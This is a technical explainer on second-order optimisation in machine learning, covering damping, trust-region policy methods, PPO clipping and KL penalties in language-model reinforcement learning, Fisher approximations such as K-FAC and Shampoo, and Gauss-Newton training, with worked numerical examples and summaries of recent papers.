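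In the one-logit example that overshot, F is 0.0099 and the undamped step is 49.5 logits. Adding damping of λ = 0.1 reduces the step to 0.49/(0.0099 + 0.1) = 4.46 logits, which takes p from 0.01 to about 0.47. The loss falls from 2.31 to 0.695 nats, close to its minimum of 0.693.

A learning rate of 0.09 would have shortened that step by the same amount, so damping has no advantage with one parameter. With two parameters, damping and lowering the learning rate have different effects. Suppose the model has a second, independent logit with p = 0.30, the target for both outcomes is 0.50, and the loss is the sum of the two cross-entropies.

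| Step | First outcome, from 0.01 | Second outcome, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamped | 1.000 | 0.526 |
| Undamped, whole step shrunk 11-fold | 0.466 | 0.318 |
| Damped, λ = 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.450 |

The second logit's undamped step was already good. Shrinking the whole step to fix the first logit removes most of the second logit's step, while damping keeps about two thirds of it. Martens objects to relying on the learning rate alone for this reason. He adds that in Hessian-free optimisation, damped updates with a learning rate of 1 made much more progress than undamped updates rescaled to their best length.

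The damped step also minimises the undamped quadratic model among all steps of the same length or shorter. Tikhonov damping therefore imposes a trust region, a ball around the current parameters, and λ sets its radius indirectly. Optimisers such as Adam also add a small constant to their curvature estimate. Martens argues that this constant makes more sense as damping than as protection against dividing by numbers near zero, which is the usual explanation.

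A drawback of the ball is that its shape depends on the coordinates. The undamped natural gradient step is the same in any coordinates, to first order, because F becomes KᵀFK, where K is the Jacobian of the change of coordinates. For the damped step to be the same too, λI would have to become λKᵀK, but damping in the new coordinates adds λI again. The two terms are equal only if KᵀK = I, meaning the change of coordinates is a rotation or a reflection.

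Damping makes the update depend even on the parameter's units. If we write the logit as 10φ and use φ as the parameter, F becomes 0.99 and the gradient becomes −4.9. Damping with λ = 0.1 then moves the logit by 45.0, almost as far as with no damping. If we write the logit as φ/10 instead, the same λ moves it by only 0.049. Without damping, the logit moves by 49.5 in both cases, as it does when the logit itself is the parameter.

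### Comparing the predicted and actual fall in loss

The right λ depends on how far the quadratic model is accurate, and the model contains no information about that. The Levenberg–Marquardt rule finds out by trying the step:

1. Compute the damped step d.
2. Compute the fall in loss that the quadratic model predicts, −gᵀd − ½dᵀFd.
3. Evaluate the loss at θ + d, and divide the actual fall by the predicted one. The result is the reduction ratio, ρ.
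4. If ρ is above ¾, multiply λ by a constant slightly below 1. If ρ is below ¼, divide λ by that constant. Otherwise leave λ alone.

Some versions also reject any step that raises the loss. Some include the damping penalty in the prediction; leaving it out, as here, tests the quadratic model itself. The check takes one extra forward pass through the network and doesn't have to be done at every step.

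The table applies the rule to the first step of the one-logit example with four values of λ.

| λ | Step (logits) | Predicted fall in loss (nats) | Actual fall (nats) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 12.1 | −20.1 | −1.66 |
| 0.01 | 24.6 | 9.06 | −7.71 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | 4.46 | 2.09 | 1.61 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.237 | 0.236 | 1.00 |

The first two ratios are negative because those steps raise the loss. With λ = 1 the prediction is almost perfect, but the step lowers the loss very little. A ratio close to 1 is therefore a reason to reduce the damping.

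The best λ also changes during training. After the step with λ = 0.1, p is 0.47 and F has grown to 0.249. An undamped step would now land almost exactly on the target, but keeping λ at 0.1 makes the step 29% too short. Martens concludes that no fixed λ suits a whole training run, which is an argument for the adaptive rule and against the constants in Adam-like methods.

A good reduction ratio is not a reliable guide to the divergence. The step with λ = 0.1 passes the test with a ratio of 0.77, but its KL divergence from the old model to the new one is 0.573 nats, nearly six times the predicted 0.098. The ratio stays acceptable despite this error because the linear term, 2.18 nats, makes up most of the predicted loss reduction, and the curvature term is small even after we correct it. To keep the new predictions close to the old ones, we have to measure the divergence itself.

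### Trust-region policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which assigns probabilities to actions in each state and is trained to increase the total reward. The data come from the policy's own behaviour, so after an update they may describe states and actions that are rare under the new policy. The estimate of how much an update will help is therefore reliable only if the update does not change the policy much.

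Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made this precise. Their surrogate objective estimates the new policy's reward using states that the old policy visited. They proved that the true reward is at least the surrogate minus a constant C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

$$C = \frac{4\,\epsilon\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times ε, which would permit only tiny steps.

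The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed divergence budget δ. It also limits the average divergence over states, since enforcing a separate limit in every state is impractical. Each update has three stages:

1. **Direction.** Solve Fs = g for s, where g is the gradient of the surrogate. The conjugate gradient method does this approximately using only products of F with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations enough, and computing the products on a tenth of the data kept their total cost close to that of the gradient.
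2. **Length.** Multiply s by β = √(2δ/sᵀFs), so that the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of exactly δ.
3. **Backtracking.** Compute the true average divergence and the surrogate at the proposed point. If the divergence exceeds δ or the surrogate has not improved, shorten the step by a constant factor and try again.

With a KL limit of 0.01 nats and a starting probability of p = 0.01, the quadratic formula gives a step of √(0.02/0.0099) = 1.42 logits. An upward step of that size takes p to 0.040, but the true KL divergence is about 0.017 nats, so TRPO rejects it. If each retry halves the step, the next proposal takes p to 0.020 with a divergence of about 0.003 nats, which is within the limit. This uses only about a third of the allowed divergence, although an upward step of up to 1.16 logits would have been within the limit.

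Measuring the step by divergence also makes it independent of the parameter's units. The first proposed step is 1.42 logits whether the parameter is the logit, ten times the logit or a tenth of it. Nonlinear changes of coordinates can still alter the step.

Schulman and colleagues report that without backtracking, TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. They also compared TRPO with the natural gradient at a fixed step size, on balancing a pole and on three simulated robots. For the fixed-step method, they tried several step sizes, a factor of three apart, and used the best. It did well on the pole and the swimming robot but never learned to make the hopping or walking robot move forward. TRPO solved all four tasks with the same budget of 0.01. The comparison used five runs per method, and the policies for the robot tasks had at most 8,206 parameters. It does not separate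 the benefit of scaling each step to a budget from that of backtracking.

Replacing the largest divergence with the average was originally a heuristic. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that limiting the average also gives a δ-dependent worst-case bound on how much performance can fall in one update.

Neither result limits the total change over many updates. In the one-logit model, nine or ten updates that each reach the 0.01-nat divergence limit can take p from 0.01 to 0.50. The divergences of the individual updates sum to about 0.1 nats, but the divergence from the first model to the last is 0.64 nats. For small steps in the same direction, divergence from the first model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because it behaves like a squared distance.

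### Comparing approximations in control tasks

TRPO handles F through matrix-vector products, but other methods store an approximation. *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Gebotys, Wong and Clausi, 2022) compared five methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. The diagonal method keeps only the diagonal of F. K-FAC and EKFAC approximate the block of F for each layer, while TENGraD inverts each block exactly. The fifth is the Hessian-free method, which TRPO uses.

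| Approximation | Performance (maximum 100) | Standard deviation across seeds | Steps to reach a set score (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 12.5 | 12,338 | 2,170 |
| K-FAC | 29.0 | 178 | 1,263 |
| EKFAC | 61.9 | 235 | 1,316 |
| Hessian-free | 68.7 | 107 | 1,708 |
| TENGraD | 85.7 | 182 | 1,425 |

Gebotys and colleagues measured performance by dividing each approximation's best average return during training by the highest that any approximation reached on that task, then averaging over tasks. No approximation performed best on every task. TENGraD had the best average but took about 42% longer than the Hessian-free method to process the same number of steps. The diagonal method diverged late in training on some tasks, which explains its very large spread.

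Gebotys and colleagues attribute TENGraD's result to its accuracy. That explanation is doubtful, because TENGraD ignores all entries of F that link different layers, whereas the Hessian-free method includes them. Because of memory limits, TENGraD also used batches of 6,000 steps when the others used 15,000, so it made more updates from the same amount of data. They report that TENGraD still came first after they tuned the batch sizes, but they tuned them on only one task, HalfCheetah.

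They also tried combining tuned batch sizes with a natural gradient for the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. TENGraD's return rose by 181% on the swimming task, but returns fell for all five approximations on three of the seven tasks, by 14% to 86%.

Step control also varied between methods, because each was tuned to use a damping value of 0.1 or 0.01 and either a backtracking line search or a cap on the step size. The table therefore compares complete training recipes. The study measured returns but did not compare predicted with actual divergence, so it cannot show whether a better matrix made the quadratic model more accurate.

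### Clipping in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to fine-tune language models, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Most of this work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 successor to TRPO, or a variant such as GRPO. PPO drops both the Fisher matrix and the line search. For each token in the training text, it computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio moves outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training was pushing it, PPO sets that token's gradient to zero.

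Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further, but it doesn't reverse the movement that has already happened. Updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio further out. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that clipping doesn't strictly bound the ratio or enforce any well-defined limit on divergence. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the finding about KL divergence to work from 2020, before PPO became common for language models.

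*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two tokens to show that the ratio is also a poor measure of divergence. When the first token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, so PPO's clipping can let the change through. When the second token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, which is far outside the clipping range, so PPO blocks the change. If we treat each token as one outcome and all other tokens as the alternative, the first change has a KL divergence of 0.181 nats, about nineteen times the second's 0.0095.

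Qi and colleagues consider the second case a fault because it slows learning of useful tokens that start out rare. But the KL divergence gives rare outcomes so little weight that a limit on it also permits a hundredfold rise in the probability of a rare and harmful token, which a limit on the ratio would not allow.

Qi and colleagues investigated what makes training collapse by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed, even with a very small learning rate.

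Some methods with a trust region also collapsed, because they measured the policy's change from the wrong starting point. Language-model training typically uses one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and numerical differences between the two give different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Many open-source implementations measure the change from probabilities that the second program recomputes. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable method to these recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch between the programs grew and performance collapsed.

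At most 0.5% of updates caused the damage. These updates penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, and blocking only them was enough to stabilise training. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The average divergence over all tokens could easily look acceptable even when the probabilities of a few tokens changed this much.

The proposed method, DPPO, keeps PPO's structure but estimates the divergence at each token, usually from the probability of the sampled token alone, to decide whether to block the update. In tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, it was more stable and learned faster than the PPO variants.

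However, DPPO still works by blocking gradients, which does not undo a change that has already happened. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about any method that zeroes the gradients of outlying tokens. Removing a token from the loss does not reduce the divergence, which is a property of the two policies. The paper's remedy is to discard the whole sequence if any token exceeds the limit.

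Other recent methods build the limit into the update in different ways:

- *TROLL* (2025) replaces each token's new distribution, during training, with a nearby one inside a KL region around the old distribution. Tokens at the limit still contribute gradients, so training can bring them back.
- *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but calculates the range from a divergence limit and the token's probability. With a budget of 0.01 nats, for example, a token at 0.50 could rise to 0.57, a ratio of 1.14, while a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.031, a ratio of 3.1.
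- *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth penalty on divergence, which pushes the policy back when it leaves the trust region.

### Penalties that do not penalise the intended divergence

Many training runs also include a KL penalty that discourages drift from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This penalty addresses drift that builds up over many steps, which limits on each step don't prevent. The intended penalty is the KL divergence from the current model to the reference. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is impossible, so programs estimate it from samples.

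In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two common estimators of the KL penalty. K1 is −ln r and K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. Both are correct on average. But training uses the penalty's gradient, which depends on both the choice of estimator and whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

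| Estimator and placement | Is the average gradient correct? | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, it is zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The second row contains a zero because the score averages to zero over the model's own samples, an identity that also underlies the Fisher matrix. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of −ln r is the score of the sampled token. The penalty therefore has no average effect at any strength and only adds noise. Shah and colleagues tested strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 while training two models on mathematics problems. Training became unstable at 0.1 and 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, and at every strength except 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

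The last row is the configuration that GRPO made popular. For a single token, its average gradient is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the current model. The two directions agree to second order, so the error is small near the reference and grows as the model moves away. If the reference gives an outcome probability 0.01 and the current model gives it 0.50, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.49 instead of 1.15. With the two probabilities swapped, the gradient's size is 0.49 instead of 0.045. In texts longer than one token, this configuration also leaves out the effect of earlier tokens on the divergence of later ones.

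Shah and colleagues found that using K1 in the reward, the configuration with the correct average gradient, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. That result applies when the samples come from the current model. Large training systems often sample from a slightly older model, and then none of the four configurations has the correct average gradient, although a KL penalty could still stabilise training.

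## Whether the error lies in the matrix or in the quadratic model

The worked examples so far used the exact Fisher matrix F, because the models were small enough to write it down. For large networks F is too big to store, so practical methods use an approximation that takes less memory and computation. When a step goes wrong with these methods, the quadratic model may have been inaccurate over the length of the step, or the matrix may have been wrong at the starting point. A shorter step helps in the first case, but it doesn't correct the direction given by a wrong matrix.

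### The empirical Fisher

A very common substitute for F is the empirical Fisher. It uses the observed labels, where F uses outcomes drawn from the model:

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\, \nabla \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^\top$$

In the one-logit model at p = 0.01, with half the training outcomes equal to 1, F is 0.0099, as before. The empirical Fisher averages the two squared scores, 0.98 and 0.0001, and gives 0.49, about 50 times F. The step is therefore 1 logit instead of 49.5, and the loss falls from 2.31 to 1.82 nats instead of rising to 22.4. Here the error in the matrix happens to cancel the error of the quadratic model, so a good step is not evidence that the matrix is accurate.

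Martens gives an example in which the matrix is the only possible source of error. The model predicts the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the only training example is 0. The loss is ½θ² plus a constant, which is exactly quadratic, and F is 1 everywhere, so a natural gradient step with learning rate 1 reaches the minimum from any starting point. The gradient is θ, so the empirical Fisher is θ², and dividing the gradient by it gives a step of −1/θ. This step moves θ from 10 to only 9.9, but from 0.1 to −9.9. With a constant learning rate α, the step ends further from the minimum than it started whenever θ² is below α/2. Adam divides by a square root instead, which would make every step here the same length, so the method still couldn't converge unless α shrank.

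Classifiers have the same problem as they become confident. After one unit natural gradient step, the earlier classifier with inputs 1 and 3 gives each correct label a probability of 0.881. The next natural gradient step would move each logit by 1.1 in the right direction, while a step using the empirical Fisher would move it by 8.4. At a probability of 0.99, the moves would be 1.01 and 100.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) examines two common arguments for using the empirical Fisher. One is that it has the form of a Gauss-Newton matrix. This is true if we treat everything up to the probability of the observed label as part of the network and only the final −ln p as the loss. The earlier one-logit calculation used this split and gave G = 0.98, the squared score for outcome 1, instead of 0.0099. The split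 discards the curvature of the sigmoid or softmax, so the matrix need not resemble the Hessian even when the model fits the data perfectly.

The other argument, that the two matrices agree near a minimum, holds if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. In the one-logit example, both equal 0.25 at p = 0.50. But a network large enough to fit every training label has a gradient close to zero on each example, so its empirical Fisher is also close to zero, while the Hessian generally is not. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a logistic regression test, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and a poor one for misspecified models with at least 85%.

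They also used both matrices to train linear models, computing each gradient on the whole dataset to exclude noise. On the Boston regression dataset, the two update directions were sometimes almost opposite. The quadratic model cannot have caused this, because a linear model with squared error has an exactly quadratic loss and a constant F. On a breast cancer classification dataset, the empirical Fisher gave a good direction but poor step sizes, and on another, a1a, it worked well.

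These failures leave open why methods based on the empirical Fisher often succeed in practice. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that it measures gradient noise. If g is the average gradient and Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients, then

$$\bar F = \Sigma + g\,g^\top$$

In the one-logit example, Σ is 0.25 and g² is 0.24, so the matrix is their sum, 0.49. Dividing by it shortens steps in directions where examples disagree, which can help when each gradient comes from a small batch. This was proposed as a possible explanation, without a test.

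The true F can be estimated by sampling one label per input from the model, as Grosse describes, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. However, a training program that already has the gradients for the observed labels needs an extra backward pass to do it. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) attributes the empirical Fisher's popularity to computational savings.

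Both matrices are still in use. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses the observed label on the grounds that it matters most for the loss. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) samples labels from the model when it measures geometry, because observed labels mix the training error into the estimate. Sampling from the model is the right choice for predicting KL divergence, since ½dᵀFd depends on the model's predictions and not on which label was correct.

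### K-FAC and the correlations it drops

Even with the right labels, F is too large to invert. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which makes the inversion manageable by exploiting how layers compute their gradients.

A layer multiplies its list of inputs, a, by a weight matrix W. Let s be the score with respect to the results of that multiplication. The score with respect to W is then the outer product saᵀ. Each entry of F within the layer is therefore the average of a product of four numbers, two from a and two from s. K-FAC replaces this average with the product of two averages:

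$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\!\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\!\left[ss^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so if V is the gradient with respect to W, the layer's step is −S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block of F has 10¹² entries, while A and S have 10⁶ each.

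K-FAC keeps the correlations among a layer's inputs and those among its scores, but it drops the dependence between inputs and scores, which can change the step. In the earlier classifier with inputs 1 and 3, now at w = 1 and b = 0, the larger input gets the more confident prediction, so its expected squared score is smaller, 0.045 compared with 0.197. The exact entry of F for w is 0.30. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared score, 0.121, and gets 0.60. When the full matrices for w and b are inverted, a gradient along w alone gives a K-FAC step that changes w by about 39% less than the exact step.

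The factorisation would be exact if the inputs and scores were jointly normal. Martens and Grosse know of no reason to expect this, but they found that the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the exact F in a small digit classifier.

The simpler version of K-FAC also discards all entries of F that link different layers, while a more elaborate version keeps direct links between neighbouring layers in the inverse. In the digit classifier, the links between layers in F were too large to ignore, but the large entries of F⁻¹ were mostly in the blocks for single layers and neighbouring pairs. A matrix that looks like a poor approximation of F can still give a reasonable step, because the step uses only the inverse.

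Martens and Grosse use damping to compensate for errors in both the quadratic model and their approximation of the Fisher matrix F, so the damping strength alone doesn't identify the source of the error. If an adaptive rule settles on heavy damping, the loss may be far from quadratic over longer steps, or the approximation of F may be poor.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Several recent optimisers for language models also precondition whole weight matrices, but they start from the training gradient instead of sampled labels. Let V again be the gradient with respect to one weight matrix, now averaged over a batch. Shampoo (2018) accumulates VVᵀ in a matrix L and VᵀV in a matrix R, then updates the weights by

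$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, L^{-1/4}\, V\, R^{-1/4}$$

Shampoo developed from AdaGrad, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse square root of a sum of gradient outer products. Later work interpreted Shampoo as approximating the Gauss-Newton matrix G. SOAP runs AdamW, a variant of Adam, in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices. Muon keeps a running average of past gradients and sets all its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions) to approximately 1. If Shampoo computed L and R from only the current gradient, its update would do the same to V.

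All three methods differ from the natural gradient in several ways. They use observed labels, treat layers separately, impose a Kronecker-like structure or something simpler, and in effect take a square root of the curvature estimate. If one of them beats another, we can't attribute the result to a better approximation of F without further tests. *DyKAF* (2025) fits a more accurate Kronecker approximation to the empirical Fisher within a SOAP-style method and reports better results in pretraining and fine-tuning. These results don't by themselves show that a better approximation of F helps, because a closer fit to the empirical Fisher isn't necessarily a closer fit to F.

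### Training with the full Gauss-Newton matrix

Training without these approximations shows most directly how much they hurt optimisation. Martens and Grosse noted in 2015 that Hessian-free optimisation, which uses the full matrix through matrix-vector products, usually needed about 100 updates, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods with diagonal matrices. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters. They used cross-entropy loss, so G equals F and the full Gauss-Newton step is also the natural gradient step.

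They never formed the matrix. Each update of the model had four stages:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters.
2. Replace the cross-entropy loss on the linearised network with its second-order Taylor expansion. The minimum of the resulting quadratic is at −G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient.
3. Search for that minimum with many small Muon updates, each on a fresh batch of 128 sequences.
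4. Measure the true loss at five fractions of the proposed step, from the full step down to a quarter of it, and take the best.

The main measure was the number of updates the 150-million-parameter model took to reach a validation loss of 3.25 nats. All runs began from the same AdamW warm-up. The batches were large enough that increasing their size would barely have reduced the number of updates. A layerwise version solved a separate problem for each layer with the other layers fixed, which removes the entries of G that link layers.

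| Method | Tokens per update (millions) | Updates to reach 3.25 | Total tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 | 54 | 13 |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 | 78 | 9 |
| SOAP | 240 | 292 | 70 |
| Muon | 40 | about 860 | 35 |

Layerwise Gauss-Newton needed 24 more updates than the full method but used less data, because its batches were half the size. Most of SOAP's disadvantage therefore doesn't come from ignoring links between layers. It may come from how SOAP approximates the curvature within each layer. The line search may also contribute, since both Gauss-Newton versions used one to check their steps against the true loss.

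The layerwise version also needed smaller steps to train stably, with step-size options as small as about 4% of the proposed step. This fits Karakida and Osawa's finding that the separate corrections from each layer add up to a step that is too large.

The count of 54 updates is better read as the number of times Abreu and colleagues had to build a new approximation of the network to reach the target. Each update uses 240 million tokens and contains about 1,800 Muon updates on the approximate problem, so the whole run contains nearly 100,000 Muon updates, which have to run one after another. SOAP's 292 updates each need only one gradient, which many processors can compute in parallel. Abreu and colleagues present their method as a tool for analysis and report that it is about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

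Gauss-Newton's advantage also depends on batch size. When Abreu and colleagues trained each model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, which allowed about 20 updates, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW stayed above 4.4. AdamW needed batches a hundred times smaller to reach 3.4.

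Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, show that gradient noise can make Newton's method do worse than stochastic gradient descent even when the matrix and the quadratic model are both correct. They compared the two methods on an exactly quadratic loss with noisy gradients. Newton's method removes the initial error faster, but it amplifies noise in flat directions, where it divides the gradient by a small curvature. They proved that gradient descent can do better with small batches and Newton's method with large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum.

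Their experiments on language models showed similar reversals among the approximate methods. With each optimiser tuned separately at every batch size, SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. The ratio of 292 to 54 therefore does not carry over to ordinary batch sizes.

These comparisons use validation loss, so more accurate curvature did not harm predictions on held-out text from the same source. Abreu and colleagues did not test whether the resulting models do worse on other kinds of text or after fine-tuning.

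### Keeping the full loss on a linearised network

Abreu and colleagues tested whether the quadratic expansion of the loss was limiting the method by also running a version that skips stage 2. This version linearises the network as before but minimises the full cross-entropy loss of the linearised network. On the 150-million-parameter model, the two versions reached almost the same loss. Abreu and colleagues conclude that most of the gain does not require the loss's higher-order terms.

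That conclusion needs a qualification, because only the quadratic version needed a line search to train stably. In the one-logit model, the logit is the parameter itself, so linearising changes nothing, and minimising the full loss lands exactly on the target of p = 0.50. The quadratic version instead proposes the 49.5-logit step. Even a quarter of that step, the shortest option in the study's line search, would raise the loss from 2.31 to 3.89 nats. The study's experiment therefore shows only that a quadratic loss with a line search can match the full loss without one, and the higher-order terms may still be large.

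The comparison also does not test the network's curvature, because both versions linearise the network. For example, a network with two weights and output uv might be trained by squared error to output 1, starting from u = v = 0.1. Squared error is already quadratic in the output, so both versions would propose the same step, to u = v = 5.05, and comparing them would show no difference. The linearised network predicts an output of 1 there, but the true output is 25.5.

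### The cost of linearising the network

Abreu and colleagues indirectly measure how much performance is lost by optimising an approximation of the network. Their Gauss-Newton runs use Muon to solve the approximate inner problem with batches of about 128,000 tokens, so they also trained the true network with Muon at the same batch size. They call the resulting loss the upper bound on their method's performance, because that run doesn't use the approximation. The gap between this loss and that of the Gauss-Newton runs is a rough estimate of the approximation's effect.

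The gap has several causes besides linearisation:

- The Gauss-Newton runs also replace the loss with a quadratic, and the comparison does not separate the two changes.
- Muon does not fully solve the inner problem. The choice of inner optimiser affected the results, and starting each inner problem from the previous solution helped, which suggests that the proposed steps were not exactly −G⁻¹g.
- The line search and the learning-rate schedule differ from those of ordinary Muon training.
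- Muon on the true network gets a fresh gradient after every small update. With batches of 120 million tokens, the Gauss-Newton method keeps one linear approximation for about 900 of them. The gap therefore includes the cost of the fixed-matrix assumption as well as of the curvature that the approximation omits at the start.

The bound is also not guaranteed to hold, because removing the network's curvature might help. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Error whitening* that it does. They show that continuous-time Gauss-Newton training with cross-entropy shrinks every prediction error at the same relative rate if the network can fit any small change in its outputs. Newton's method lacks this property because the network's own curvature distorts the change in outputs. In their experiments on regression, physics problems and control-type problems, Gauss-Newton methods beat Newton's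 method, Adam and Muon. The problems were small, and their version of Newton's method set the Hessian's negative eigenvalues to zero, so the results do not cover the unmodified Hessian.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the linearised network more directly. They trained a language model of about the same size, 150 million parameters without its embeddings, on 3 billion tokens with Adam. At every tenth of the run, they saved the model and continued training for another 10% of the tokens on each of two approximations built at that point. One linearised the network and kept the full loss, and the other also made the loss quadratic. They kept the optimiser's state and learning rates the same, so only the loss function changed.

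They then measured the true loss at the resulting parameters. The table gives the share of the whole training run for which the gap between this loss and the original run's loss stayed at or below 10% of the improvement since the starting point. This share can be at most 10%.

| Batch (sequences) | Loss on the linearised network | Start at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
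| 1 | Full | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Full | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

Neither approximation uses K-FAC or a similar shortcut, so errors in the matrix cannot explain the failures. Early in training, both fail almost immediately, even though one keeps the full loss, which means the linearised network is already inaccurate. In the middle of training, the approximation with the full loss stays accurate for longer than the quadratic one, so the loss's higher-order terms matter for predicting the course of training.

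The late agreement may partly reflect a falling learning rate, which makes the parameters move less. When Meterez and colleagues held the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters instead, the approximations followed the real run very poorly. The curvature omitted from G was also not always small. G has no negative eigenvalues, but with batches of 1,024 sequences, the Hessian in Adam's rescaled coordinates had negative eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than its positive ones.

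The early failures are compatible with the fast progress that Abreu and colleagues saw at the same stage, because a step can lower the loss a lot even if the approximation predicts the new loss badly. Their runs began after a warm-up on 5% of the standard token budget, and each update kept one approximation for 240 million tokens, or 8% of that budget. In the later study, which used different models, data and optimisers, approximations built at 10% of training stayed accurate for at most 0.3% of training. Yet ten of Abreu and colleagues' Gauss-Newton updates brought the loss below 3.75 nats while the other optimisers had barely improved. The line search needs only one of its five candidate steps to lower the loss on the true network.

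## How curvature changes during training: the edge of stability

A quadratic approximation made at one point in training becomes less accurate as the parameters move, because the Hessian H and the Fisher matrix F change with them. When a network trains by gradient descent on its whole dataset, its sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of H) usually rises to a value set by the learning rate and then stays close to it. Above that value, a quadratic model of the loss predicts that training will diverge.

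### Why gradient descent diverges on a sharp quadratic

Researchers who study this subject write the learning rate as η instead of α. As in the earlier quadratic example, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector of H by 1 − ηλ, so after k steps an initial distance e₀ has become

$$e_k = (1-\eta\lambda)^k\, e_0$$

On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the distance shrinks to zero only when λ is less than 2/η. At exactly 2/η, the parameter keeps jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, and above 2/η, each jump lands further away than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. A direction with λ = 210 then multiplies the distance by −1.1 per step,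 so the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, and one such eigenvalue is enough to make training diverge.

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η. If a network trained with squared error fits every example perfectly, H equals F at that point, so the largest eigenvalue of F also sets the limit. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) derives the threshold for this case in terms of F alone.

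### Sharpness rises to the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that successful training usually does not keep the sharpness safely below 2/η. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set, so random sampling played no part.

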